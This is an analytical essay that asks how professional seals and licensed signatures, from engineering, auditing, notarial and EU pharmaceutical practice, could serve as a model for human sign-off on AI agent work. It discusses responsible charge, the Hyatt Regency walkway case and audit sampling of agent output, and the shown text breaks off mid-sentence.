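# Professional seals and licensed signatures as a model for sign-off on AI agent work

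## What a licensed signature promises

A licensed signature is the signature or seal of someone whom the law admits to a role and can remove from it. Engineers sign building plans, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and notaries sign certificates about who signed a deed. In the European Union, a named expert called a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. Most of the people who rely on these documents, such as tenants, investors and patients, cannot repeat the work behind them. They depend on the signer being competent and having something to lose if the work is bad.

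Work by AI agents requires the same trust, but an agent cannot answer for its work as a person would. Suppose an agent hands over a two-hundred-page feasibility report or the design of a retaining wall. The client can read it, but redoing it would cost so much that there would be no reason to have used the agent. A human consultant could lose their licence, savings and career over bad work, which gives the client some reason to trust them. The agent has none of these to lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the traditional position in criminal law that an agent cannot bear responsibility for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent and capacity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the practical obstacle that an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company open a new one to escape its debts.

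An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) dates the wide use of agents at work to January 2026. The signer is the named human who signs or seals a piece of work and answers for it. Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of work for use, and it can be as little as a click on an approval button. An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, made by a person whom others can hold to it. A seal is the stamp or electronic mark of a licensed or commissioned person, and the law restricts its use. A licence is permission to practise, granted by a body that can revoke it.

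Instead of requiring a human signer, the law might hold the agent itself accountable. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a similar test to AI and concludes that in too many cases people can neither question nor sanction it. Questioning is probably less of a problem now, because current agents will answer as many questions as people ask, though the answers may not be accurate, but agents still don't face consequences.

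Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites, describe two ways to make AI agents legally accountable. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human. The other gives the agent legal personhood and its own assets, from which a court could compensate people it harmed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* sketches something close to the second, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance.

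*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that human accountability will not be enough by itself, because holding the human behind an agent liable is harder and less effective than it looks, even when that person is easy to find. It compares relying on human liability alone to a legal system that held a supermarket chain liable for an employee's murderous rampage but not the employee. The comparison is strong, but it assumes that a sanction can reach the employee and keep applying. That is doubtful for agents because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, a new instance can start from scratch under a new ID. The identity and registration systems needed to sanction agents also do not yet exist, as Hadfield and Koh observe, while human signers, licensing boards and courts already do.

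There is demand for the human version too. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), who govern the use of AI inside large organisations, want a clear human owner for what agents do, and one of them insisted on human validation before an agent changes the settings on machinery. They also report that monitoring every agent and decision is difficult. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on that difficulty. They argue that agents make execution cheap, while checking stays expensive because it takes expert time. They expect doctors and engineers to earn their fees by spot-checking the machine's output and, in effect, underwriting it. This is a prediction from an economic model, but it describes rather well what a signature on agent work would have to be.

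### Four things a signature can do

*Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a report by the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), describes how common-law courts have treated signatures over the past 150 years or so. They accepted crosses, initials, pseudonyms, printed names and rubber stamps, and came to care more about what the signer intended than about the form of the mark. UNCITRAL finds that signatures on paper have three main functions: they identify the signer, give evidence that this person was involved in the act of signing, and connect the person with the content. It also notes that people sometimes sign to associate themselves with a document that someone else wrote, as anyone who signs an agent's report does.

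By signing a document, a professional can identify themselves, assert a fact, accept responsibility, and risk a penalty.

Identification is the most modest of these promises. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *Nebraska Administrative Code* gives the seal's whole purpose as helping people identify the professional responsible for a design.

What a signature asserts also varies a great deal. *Professional Engineer Stamp Requirements for all 50 States* (Ellis, 2019) takes an American engineer's stamp to mean three things: that the engineer prepared the work or directly supervised it, that the engineer is competent to do it, and that the design conforms to the applicable codes. The first two are about the engineer rather than the design, so they could be false even if the design is sound.

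Under Alabama's rule, as described in a survey of state sealing laws by the law firm Baker Donelson, an engineer who applies the seal signifies compliance with the rules and accepts responsibility for it. The engineer is therefore making both a claim about the present and a commitment about the future.

Strangers give that acceptance weight because the signer risks a penalty. The mildest is professional discipline. A 2026 ethics programme for engineers from NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, lists restrictions on the area of practice, extra education and re-examination among the measures open to the state's licensing board. A signer whose licence is suspended or revoked loses their living, and the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) lets member states suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. People who relied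 on the signature and lost money can claim damages, and *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026) treats private litigation as a threat to audit firms alongside enforcement by regulators. The worst cases, typically those in which the signer knowingly certified something false, can lead to prosecution and a fine or prison.

A signature need not do all four. In a note on the first page of their paper on AI and jobs, Dominski and colleagues state that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the scripts that assemble the tables and create the figures, and that they "take responsibility for all text, code, and results." The note identifies three people and records that they accept responsibility, but it does not describe how they checked the scripts. They risk their reputations, which is a real stake for academics,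 but no licence depends on the note, and a reader has no board to complain to.

### When a self-interested signer checks

None of this guarantees that the signer has looked at the work. A simple model shows when a signer who cares only about personal gain and loss would bother. Let q be the chance that the work contains an error that a check would catch, p the chance that someone traces the error back to the signer, L what the signer then loses, and c the cost of checking. A signer who signs unread faces an expected loss of q × p × L. A signer who checks pays c for certain, catches the error if it is there, and escapes that loss. Errors that no check would catch cost the signer the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. The signer checks when

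q × p × L > c

If q is 5%, p is 20%, L is $500,000 and c is $4,000, the expected loss from signing without reading is 0.05 × 0.20 × $500,000 = $5,000. That is more than $4,000, so the signer checks.

The margin is only $1,000. If the chance of tracing fell from 20% to 15%, the expected loss would be $3,750 and the same signer would sign without reading. Better agents lower q, which also reduces the expected loss. Because the terms multiply, even a very large penalty adds little to the expected loss when p is close to zero. Identifying the signer mainly raises p, and exposing the signer to a penalty mainly raises L. An approval from "the review team" may leave both low.

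Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version. Their worker decides how often to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort s to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, so the chance of catching an error that is present is a rising function φ(s). Effort has a cost, C(s). The worker's net gain from checking is

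(1 − a) × [(b + ℓ) × w − k] × φ(s) − C(s)

where a is the chance that the AI gets the task right, b the worker's reward for success, ℓ the worker's loss from failure, w the chance that the worker succeeds when redoing the task by hand, and k the cost of redoing it. The simple inequality is still visible in this. The product (1 − a) × φ(s) does the job of q, the bracket does the job of p × L (less the trouble of fixing what the check turns up), and C(s) is c.

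The longer version adds the position of the institution that employs the worker. In the paper's default numbers, which are in arbitrary units, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose that the effort of doing the task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 2.5, that the institution's payoff falls by 30% of that amount, and that this worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth any effort. The worker then averages 2.0 by working by hand and 3.1 by handing the task to the AI unchecked, but the same switch lowers the institution's average from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker hands over the task because that is the better choice given the worker's own stakes, not because of laziness or a false belief about the AI.

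Both models leave out conscience and professional pride. Plenty of engineers would check a design even if nobody could catch them skipping the check, because they could not stand to have signed a bad one. The inequality underestimates how much these engineers check, and by how much is an empirical question. It seems safer to read the inequality as describing the kind of signer a sign-off rule has to guard against.

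The simple model also omits harm to others that the signer does not bear, which is the more serious omission for anyone designing a rule. If the undetected error brings down a wall and costs the neighbours $10 million, the check is worth 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000 to society as a whole, and it costs $4,000. The chance of tracing the error does not affect this figure, because the wall does the same damage whether or not anyone finds out who signed. So in a very wide range of cases, everyone else would want the check but a signer who considered only their own losses would skip it. Catalini and colleagues reach the same point for whole firms. In their model, a company that deploys agents does not bear the full social cost of unchecked work, and as its liability approaches zero, its spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level. Licensing can narrow the gap by raising p and L, but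 it rarely closes the gap, because few signers own anything like $10 million.

### Four signatures compared

The rules behind the four professional signatures differ in who signs and what the signature covers. The *Model Rules* from NCEES, the council of American licensing boards, are a pattern for state law. They allow engineers to seal only work under their responsible charge, which means work they directed and controlled while it was being done. The PCAOB oversees audits of American public companies, and its *AS 3101* requires the audit firm's signature, while a separate form names the partner who led the audit. The PCAOB also requires reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The notary's entry in the table follows the notice that the California Secretary of State prescribes for certificates of acknowledgment.

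The QP's entry follows the EU's 2001 directive. A reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

| Signature | Who signs | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | The licensed engineer | The engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it |
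| Auditor's opinion | The audit firm (in the US) | The accounts are fairly presented in all material respects |
| Notary's certificate | The notary public | The identity of the person who signed, and nothing about the document's truth |
| QP's certification | The named QP | The batch was made and checked as the law and its marketing authorisation require |

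## The engineer's seal and the rule of responsible charge

Wyoming passed the first American law licensing engineers in 1907, after state officials had seen too many irrigation maps and plans by people with no training. The other states followed over the next few decades. The laws were meant to protect the public, and courts still read them that way. The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who wrote that licensing should save the public "from being victimized" and should not become an economic weapon for people who already hold licences.

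*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, reviews the state's law as it stood in 1978. The seal was the legal equivalent of the engineer's signature and made the engineer personally responsible for everything in the document. An engineer who sealed any one plan was also responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed and sealed statement that listed the documents they were vouching for and disclaimed the rest. Sealing plans that the engineer had neither prepared nor personally supervised was a misdemeanour.

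Engineers may use their seal only on work over which they had responsible charge, a term that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, defines strictly. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* says the engineer must take an active part "from conception to completion." The engineer must either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them and be able to overrule them. An engineer who had no part in developing the design and only reviews the finished drawings does not have responsible charge, however careful the review.

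State rules describe responsible charge in terms that a licensing board can check. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts such as choosing the method of work, setting up quality controls, talking to the client and correcting errors in the designs. North Carolina requires engineers to have the authority to change or reject work in progress and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

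A careful review at the end falls short of the rule for at least two reasons. First, a finished drawing shows only the decisions that someone made, so a reviewer can check the bolts on it and never learn that the designer left out a load. Second, a board cannot easily find out how carefully an engineer reviewed a set of drawings, but it can find out whether the engineer set the design criteria, met the client and sent back early drafts. The rule may therefore exclude some good reviews in order to exclude many more bad ones.

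### Plan stamping, adoption and forgery

Plan stamping is when an engineer seals drawings that someone else made outside the engineer's control. Typically a builder has finished drawings, needs a seal to get a permit, and pays an engineer to supply one. NSPE calls the practice unethical. It's tempting because the engineer collects a fee while doing almost none of the checking.

An engineer can seal another person's drawings without being a plan stamper, as the Bird case shows. Landmark Builders had hired an architect to design a warehouse and office in Independence, Missouri. The architect billed an extra $17,000 for changes the city wanted, and refused to seal the plans until Landmark paid. Landmark took the plans to an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed them, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that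 the result was substandard, but the state board ordered a three-year suspension because Bird had not supervised the architect.

The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the decision. In its reading, an engineer "prepares" plans by reviewing them thoroughly and recalculating where appropriate, even if another licensed professional drew them. It also found that one licensee has no duty to supervise another. The judges kept the stricter rule for unlicensed subordinates, whose work an engineer may seal only after supervising it directly.

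Bird reviewed the drawings only after the architect had finished them, so his seal was lawful in Missouri but would probably fail NSPE's definition. The court accepted the late review because the architect was licensed and Bird had rechecked the engineering. Missouri's later rule for an engineer who takes over from an unavailable colleague relies entirely on the successor's engineering work. The successor must build a complete design file, with criteria, calculations and building code research, and can leave only non-professional work such as drafting unchanged. The successor must also prove that this was done.

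Other arrangements divide the responsibility. In North Carolina, according to ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*, a successor engineer can take charge of the entire work or seal only the revisions, marked as such. NSPE lets one engineer seal the documents for an entire project if the engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed it. At least one state is more permissive than Missouri and lets an engineer seal plans prepared by someone exempt from licensing, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections.

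All of these rules assume that the engineer named on the seal applied it. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* warned licensees of a significant increase in the misuse of seals, which used to be rare and local. Some complaints came from people who had bought designs through the freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, the misuse of three engineers' seals was traced to Bangladesh.

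An engineer's former firm can also be responsible for a forged seal. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026) concerns a permit application for a public bathing place at an apartment complex. The application carried the apparently altered seal of an engineer who had left the firm in 2023 and had neither done nor authorised the work. The state board found that the firm and Earnest Isch, whom it had also charged, were responsible for the fraudulent seal and had offered or performed engineering services without a current licence. It proposed to fine each $20,000, and the Attorney General's office approved.

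The Maryland board recommends using digital signatures, which tie a document to its signer and reveal later changes, and routinely contacting the engineer to confirm that they worked on the project. Contacting the engineer is valuable because in many of Maryland's cases the fraud came out when an owner, official or inspector tried to do so. A digital signature would have stopped some of these forgeries, but it does not prevent plan stamping, since a plan stamper's signature is genuine.

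### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year.

The walkways hung one above the other, at the second and fourth floors. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. Each walkway's beams rested on their own nuts and washers, which carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, ran into difficulties with this arrangement and proposed two shorter sets of rods instead. One set would hang the upper walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper one, so the nuts under the upper walkway's beams would carry the weight of both walkways.

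The rods from the roof carried the same total weight in both designs, but the change increased the load on the connections between those rods and the upper walkway's beams. If each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections, an upper connection carried P in the original design and 2P after the change.

Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, tested replicas and pieces of the wreckage for the National Bureau of Standards. They found that the upper connections as built had only 31% of the capacity that the city's building code implied. With the original rod design, they would have had about 60%, which still violated the code but would have held the load on the walkways the evening of the collapse, including an estimated 63 people.

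Jack Gillum was the president of the structural engineering firm, G.C.E. International, and the structural drawings carried his seal. Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer at the firm, ran the project under Gillum's supervision. Duncan testified that the fabricator, Havens, was supposed to design the connections. But the sealed drawings made the connections look finished, and they left out load information that had been on Duncan's preliminary sketches. Havens assumed the connections were already designed. If Duncan's testimony was accurate, neither firm had engineered the connections, and each thought the other had done it.

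G.C.E. had several later chances to catch this. When Havens proposed the two sets of rods, Duncan approved them and assured the architect that they were safe, without making the necessary calculations. When the fabricator's detailed shop drawings came in for review, a technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials and asked about the change. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings, although nobody had made the detailed check that the firm's procedures required for connections like these.

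Then part of the hotel's atrium roof fell during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection personally. The engineers reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the steel in the roof.

After 27 days of hearings, Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission found both engineers grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty." The state board revoked the certificates of Duncan, Gillum and the firm. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations but struck out one finding of misconduct against Gillum over the atrium check, because the board had never charged him with it.

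Gillum and Duncan argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The judges replied that custom could not override the statute and that the engineer's duty was "non-delegable," meaning that others could do the work but the engineer still had to answer for it. Gillum also argued that a seal could not cover shop drawings made later by another company's staff, because he had no authority over them and so could not accept responsibility for their work. Under Missouri's statute, his seal did cover those drawings because he had sealed the structural drawings without a disclaimer.

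Gillum's argument is better than the result suggests, because refusing responsibility for people you cannot direct is reasonable. But that is a reason to withhold the seal or attach a disclaimer, and Gillum did neither. The owner had sealed drawings and no way to know that the engineer considered part of the work somebody else's.

The judges added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because the offence was neglecting their duty. In principle, this makes a seal far riskier for a careless signer, who can lose a licence over a sound building. But the board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse, and it is hard to see how it would have learned about the missing calculations if the walkways had held.

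### An engineer who used AI twice

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases involving anonymous engineers. It cannot take away a licence, but its opinions are a good guide to what the profession considers proper. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) sets out the board's main case on AI, Case 24-02.

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had two jobs for Client W. One was a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had been observing for more than a year. The other was a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired. So Engineer A used open-source AI drafting software for both jobs. The software was new to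 the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the output with a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording was not copied. After some small edits, Engineer A sealed the report and sent it to the client as a draft. Engineer A gave the design a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. Engineer A did not mention the AI in either case.

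Client W thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's draft, so the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had acted unethically by putting the client's private information into the AI software without permission and by not documenting the necessary technical citations.

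The board found that Engineer A acted unethically and violated licensure law by sealing the design documents without maintaining responsible charge over the AI drafting tool and its output. It did not object to the use of such tools in itself. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints for an AI program, as they would for an intern, then challenge its recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

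Some of the board's reasoning is shaky. It treated entering data into open-source software as nearly the same as publishing it, but open-source means only that anyone can use and inspect the code. An engineer can run such software on a private computer without disclosing anything. The board also first wrote that the AI's contribution warranted telling the client, then concluded that Engineer A had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. It still recommended that engineers consider telling clients.

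The more important difficulty is whether review can count when it comes after the AI has done the work. The board found that the report was under Engineer A's control, citing the review, cross-checks and edits, all of which came after the AI had written the draft. It found that the design was not under Engineer A's control, quoting the definition under which review after preparation is insufficient. If Engineer A had checked the finished design line by line and recalculated everything, the board's reasoning about the report would favour approval, but the definition, read literally, would still forbid the seal. Case 24-02 doesn't settle this, because the review of the design was too poor to pass on either view.

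### What the licensing boards ask for

Licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, calls AI a tool like other software and concludes that no new rule is needed. Licensees must review the output for completeness and accuracy, answer for whatever they seal, and use AI only on projects they are already competent to do. These requirements do not rule out reviewing the work only at the end.

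NCEES, the council of licensing boards, asked for somewhat more in a position statement it adopted in 2025. It too called AI a tool, but it wanted engineers to oversee and validate all critical processes, make independent checks before using the output, and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. It also urged its member boards to write specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but cautioned that it was not part of Idaho's law or rules.

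North Carolina has the most demanding test. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved in July 2025, require that a licensee be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program. The licensee should also review work in progress, use only data that a licensee has verified, and keep records of the inputs, outputs and validation.

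The wording requires an engineer to be able to reproduce the work, but not to actually reproduce it. An engineer who uses AI to design something they could never have designed themselves therefore fails the test, but a competent engineer could pass without having checked the design. The requirements for oversight and records have to cover that gap. It is doubtful that anyone could reproduce a very large body of agent output.

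PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, gives more detailed guidance in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (May 2026). Engineers there must test an AI tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. For tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect, including most of those built on large language models, the regulator accepts that full verification may be impractical and expects a closer independent review of the output instead. Engineers must disclose AI use wherever it materially influences what they deliver, whereas NSPE only encourages disclosure. They cannot blame the software in a disciplinary hearing, and the complaints committee will look at their records of what they verified.

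None of this guidance lets an engineer hand responsibility to the AI, and people in the industry seem to accept that. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on 21 interviews with people from engineering firms, insurers, clients, technology vendors, law and licensing. Every group held that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work. The institute chose the participants for their experience and did not try to measure opinion across the profession, but the agreement is still notable because insurers and vendors have different interests here.

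There is less agreement on what the engineer must do to justify taking responsibility. Zana Raybon, the executive director of Florida's board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's product, but doesn't answer. NCARB, the architects' licensing council, also calls AI a tool, and according to Building Enclosure it plans to reassess what "responsible control," the architects' version of responsible charge, should require.

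### Tool, junior or supplier

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a soil report, a site survey and a client's brief for a retaining wall one evening, and by morning the agent has produced drawings and calculations. To do so, it chose a type of wall, assumed a groundwater level, decided which loads to combine and sized the steel. Whether the engineer can seal the design depends a good deal on how we classify the agent.

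If the agent is a tool, it is like structural analysis software. NSPE's ethics board treated computer-aided design as a tool in 1990, when it allowed engineers to seal documents made with such a system. But an engineer who uses analysis software normally chooses the wall type and the groundwater level, and the program calculates the forces. In the overnight case, the agent made those choices. NSPE's definition requires the engineer, or people under the engineer's direction, to make the engineering decisions. Since a tool is not a person, nobody has made them in the required sense by morning. The engineer must either make the important choices in the evening and give them to the agent as instructions, or decide each one afresh the next day.

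Calling the agent a tool makes it clear who is to blame, but it risks encouraging too little checking. Engineers don't redo their software's arithmetic on every job, because the same inputs give the same answer and other engineers have tested the program for years. An agent, however, might assume a different groundwater level if it ran the same job twice.

NSPE's comparison with an intern fits these choices better, since interns make them too. It also makes the overnight design harder to justify. The Missouri regulation in Bird's case required the engineer to supervise "each step" of an unlicensed person's work and to have input before its completion, and an engineer who was asleep did neither. To comply, the engineer would have to divide the job into stages, for example by having the agent stop after listing its assumptions, after choosing a wall type, and before drawing the details. At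 each stop, the engineer could reject a choice before the agent based further work on it. This would lose some of the speed, but three short reviews could still take far less time than designing the wall.

The comparison has limits. A supervisor learns over months which mistakes a particular intern tends to make, and the intern has a future career to protect. An engineer with two interns might also get only a few designs a week to supervise, whereas agents could deliver twenty in a night, each with its own stops, and the engineer would not have time to supervise them all.

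If the agent is an outside supplier, the engineer receives finished plans and decides whether to adopt them. This description fits the overnight run best and has the strictest result. Bird could seal the architect's plans after a thorough review because the architect had a licence. An agent has none, so on the Missouri court's reasoning a review would not be enough. The engineer would be safest following the rule for successors and redoing the criteria, the calculations and the code research, keeping only the agent's drafting. The state that lets engineers adopt work by people exempt from licensing might be more lenient, but a court would first have to decide whether its statute covers something that isn't a person.

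A company that sells agent-made designs could employ its own licensed engineers to seal them. The buyer's engineer could then rely on that seal for that part of the project, as NSPE allows. But the company's engineers would have to show responsible charge over what their agents did overnight, so the same question would fall to them instead of the buyer's engineer.

The intern comparison seems the best of the three as a guide for engineers. The Texas board and NCEES call AI a tool, but NCEES and North Carolina require engineers to control the inputs, oversee the work as it happens, and check it independently, which is close to what they would require for an unlicensed assistant. An engineer who lets an agent run from start to finish has given up that supervision and has in effect received a stranger's plans. The engineer can still use them as a draft, but would need to redo the engineering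 before sealing the wall design.

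## The auditor's signed opinion and the evidence on naming the signer

An auditor examines part of the evidence behind accounts that a company's own staff prepared, then signs an opinion on them. An engineer who signed a stranger's drawings after a similar review could lose their licence. Auditors deliberately stay independent because investors want an opinion from somebody who had no hand in the figures. A person who reviews an agent's finished work is in much the same position as an auditor, so auditing is probably the nearest precedent for that review.

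In the opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under a named set of accounting rules. This is a narrower claim than many readers suppose. The auditor does not promise that every figure is right or that the shares are worth buying, and even a competent audit can miss a clever fraud.

An error is material if a reasonable investor might decide differently because of it. Before they start, auditors set a threshold in money, often based on 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $40 million before tax, that is $2 million. An auditor who finds a $30,000 error will normally ask the company to correct it, but can sign even if the company refuses. A small error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a payment to a director. Someone who reviews an agent's feasibility report has no such threshold unless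 the client supplies one. Without it, people will struggle to agree on whether a reviewer who let a mistake through did the job badly.

Reasonable assurance leaves some risk of being wrong, and the textbook way to plan for that risk is

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement. The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts contain one before the audit, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts the risk of misstatement at 50%, the tests can miss no more than one misstatement in ten. If bad bookkeeping makes a misstatement nearly certain, the tests can miss only one in twenty. Auditors often use words like "high" and "low" instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

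To judge the risk of misstatement, auditors test the company's controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch errors. For example, a company might require a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. If the auditor finds that managers did approve these payments, the auditor can examine fewer of them directly. The signed opinion therefore relies partly on checks that other people made.

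### What sixty clean items prove

Suppose the company made 10,000 payments that needed approval, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds an approval for every one. If 5% of all the payments lacked approval, the chance of picking 60 good ones would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If 5% of items had errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be just under 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 60 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. More exactly, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives 4.9%. For other sample sizes with no errors, 3 divided by the number of items is a good approximation of the upper limit.

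The 95% means that an auditor who used this method on many sets of payments with error rates of 5% or more would wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty of them. It is not the chance that this company's error rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

Sixty clean items are still consistent with an error rate just under 5%, which would mean almost 500 unapproved payments. A single error among the 60 raises that upper limit to about 7.7%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 clean items. The calculation also ignores the size of each payment, so auditors who want to know how much money is wrong often give larger payments a proportionally higher chance of being selected.

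The calculation works only if the auditor chooses items at random from a complete list and recognises the errors in the sample. An auditor who notices only 70% of those errors cannot set the limit below 7%.

Agents can make sampling less reliable because their errors may cluster within a run. Clustering does no harm to a truly random sample of the whole list, since every item is equally likely to be picked. But reading an agent's records takes effort, so a reviewer may be tempted to open six runs and check ten items in each. If the agent misread its instructions at the start of a run, all ten items from that run could be wrong. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, describes two ways this could happen. Later steps can magnify a small early error, and an agent's understanding of its goal can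 drift as the system compresses the original prompt to save space.

In the extreme case, where each run is either entirely correct or entirely wrong, the reviewer has made six observations instead of 60. Solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives p = 39%, so 60 clean items would be consistent with an agent that gets more than a third of its runs wrong.

Human clerks also make clustered errors, but in a company with thirty clerks, each clerk's bad habits affect only part of the work, while one model might do all of it. A model can also change overnight, so if the supplier updates it in July, a sample from the first half of the year is poor evidence about the second half.

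Even a random sample can miss a small cluster of errors. Suppose an agent mishandles every payment in one foreign currency, and these make up 1% of all payments. A random sample of 60 will contain none of them 55% of the time. If they are for the company's largest contracts, the accounts could be materially wrong even though the error rate is tiny. A reviewer can reduce this risk by sampling each currency separately, but only if they suspect that errors might depend on currency.

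Missing records are worse, because a sample cannot include an item that is not on the list. If the agent also made 500 payments through a tool that kept no log, the clean sample covers only the 10,000 logged payments. If 5% of the logged payments and all of the unlogged ones were wrong, 1,000 of the 10,500 payments would be wrong, or 9.5%. This case is pessimistic, but errors and missing records may well occur together, since a crash in the middle of a payment could cause both.

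Auditors have long dealt with this by not only picking entries from the ledger and looking for the evidence, but also starting from outside evidence, such as bank statements or delivery notes, and looking for the entry. An equivalent check for agents would compare the log with records that the agent cannot write, such as those of the bank or the mail server.

The FRC accepts that AI procedures can examine every item in a population instead of a sample, but warns that the evidence on each item may be less conclusive than with traditional work. There may be no way to compare the two numerically. If an AI tool examines all 10,000 payments but misses half the bad ones, the auditor still can't be certain, and needs to know about the missed half before drawing a conclusion.

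### Putting the partner's name to the audit

The argument for a licensed signature assumes that people work more carefully when they are personally accountable. Auditing is a good test of this because several countries began requiring the name or signature of the partner who led the audit, so researchers can compare audits from before and after the requirement.

In the United States, the PCAOB suggested in 2009 that partners sign audit reports personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) recounts what followed. The board thought that signing would make partners feel more accountable and let investors see who was responsible. Audit firms replied that partners already had their reputations to protect, and that more personal liability would only make audits more expensive. After six years of argument, the board adopted Rule 3211, which requires the firm to name the partner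 on a separate form within 35 days of the audit report first appearing in a filing. Steven Harris, a board member who had wanted partners to sign, called this a compromise.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where partners have had to sign the report for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits in the year before the change with those in the year after. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they used indirect measures from the accounts, including discretionary accruals. Accruals are the parts of profit that have not yet been received or paid in cash, such as an allowance for customers who will never pay. Researchers estimate a normal level for each company and treat large departures, up or down, as a sign that managers may have manipulated the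 figures and the auditor let them.

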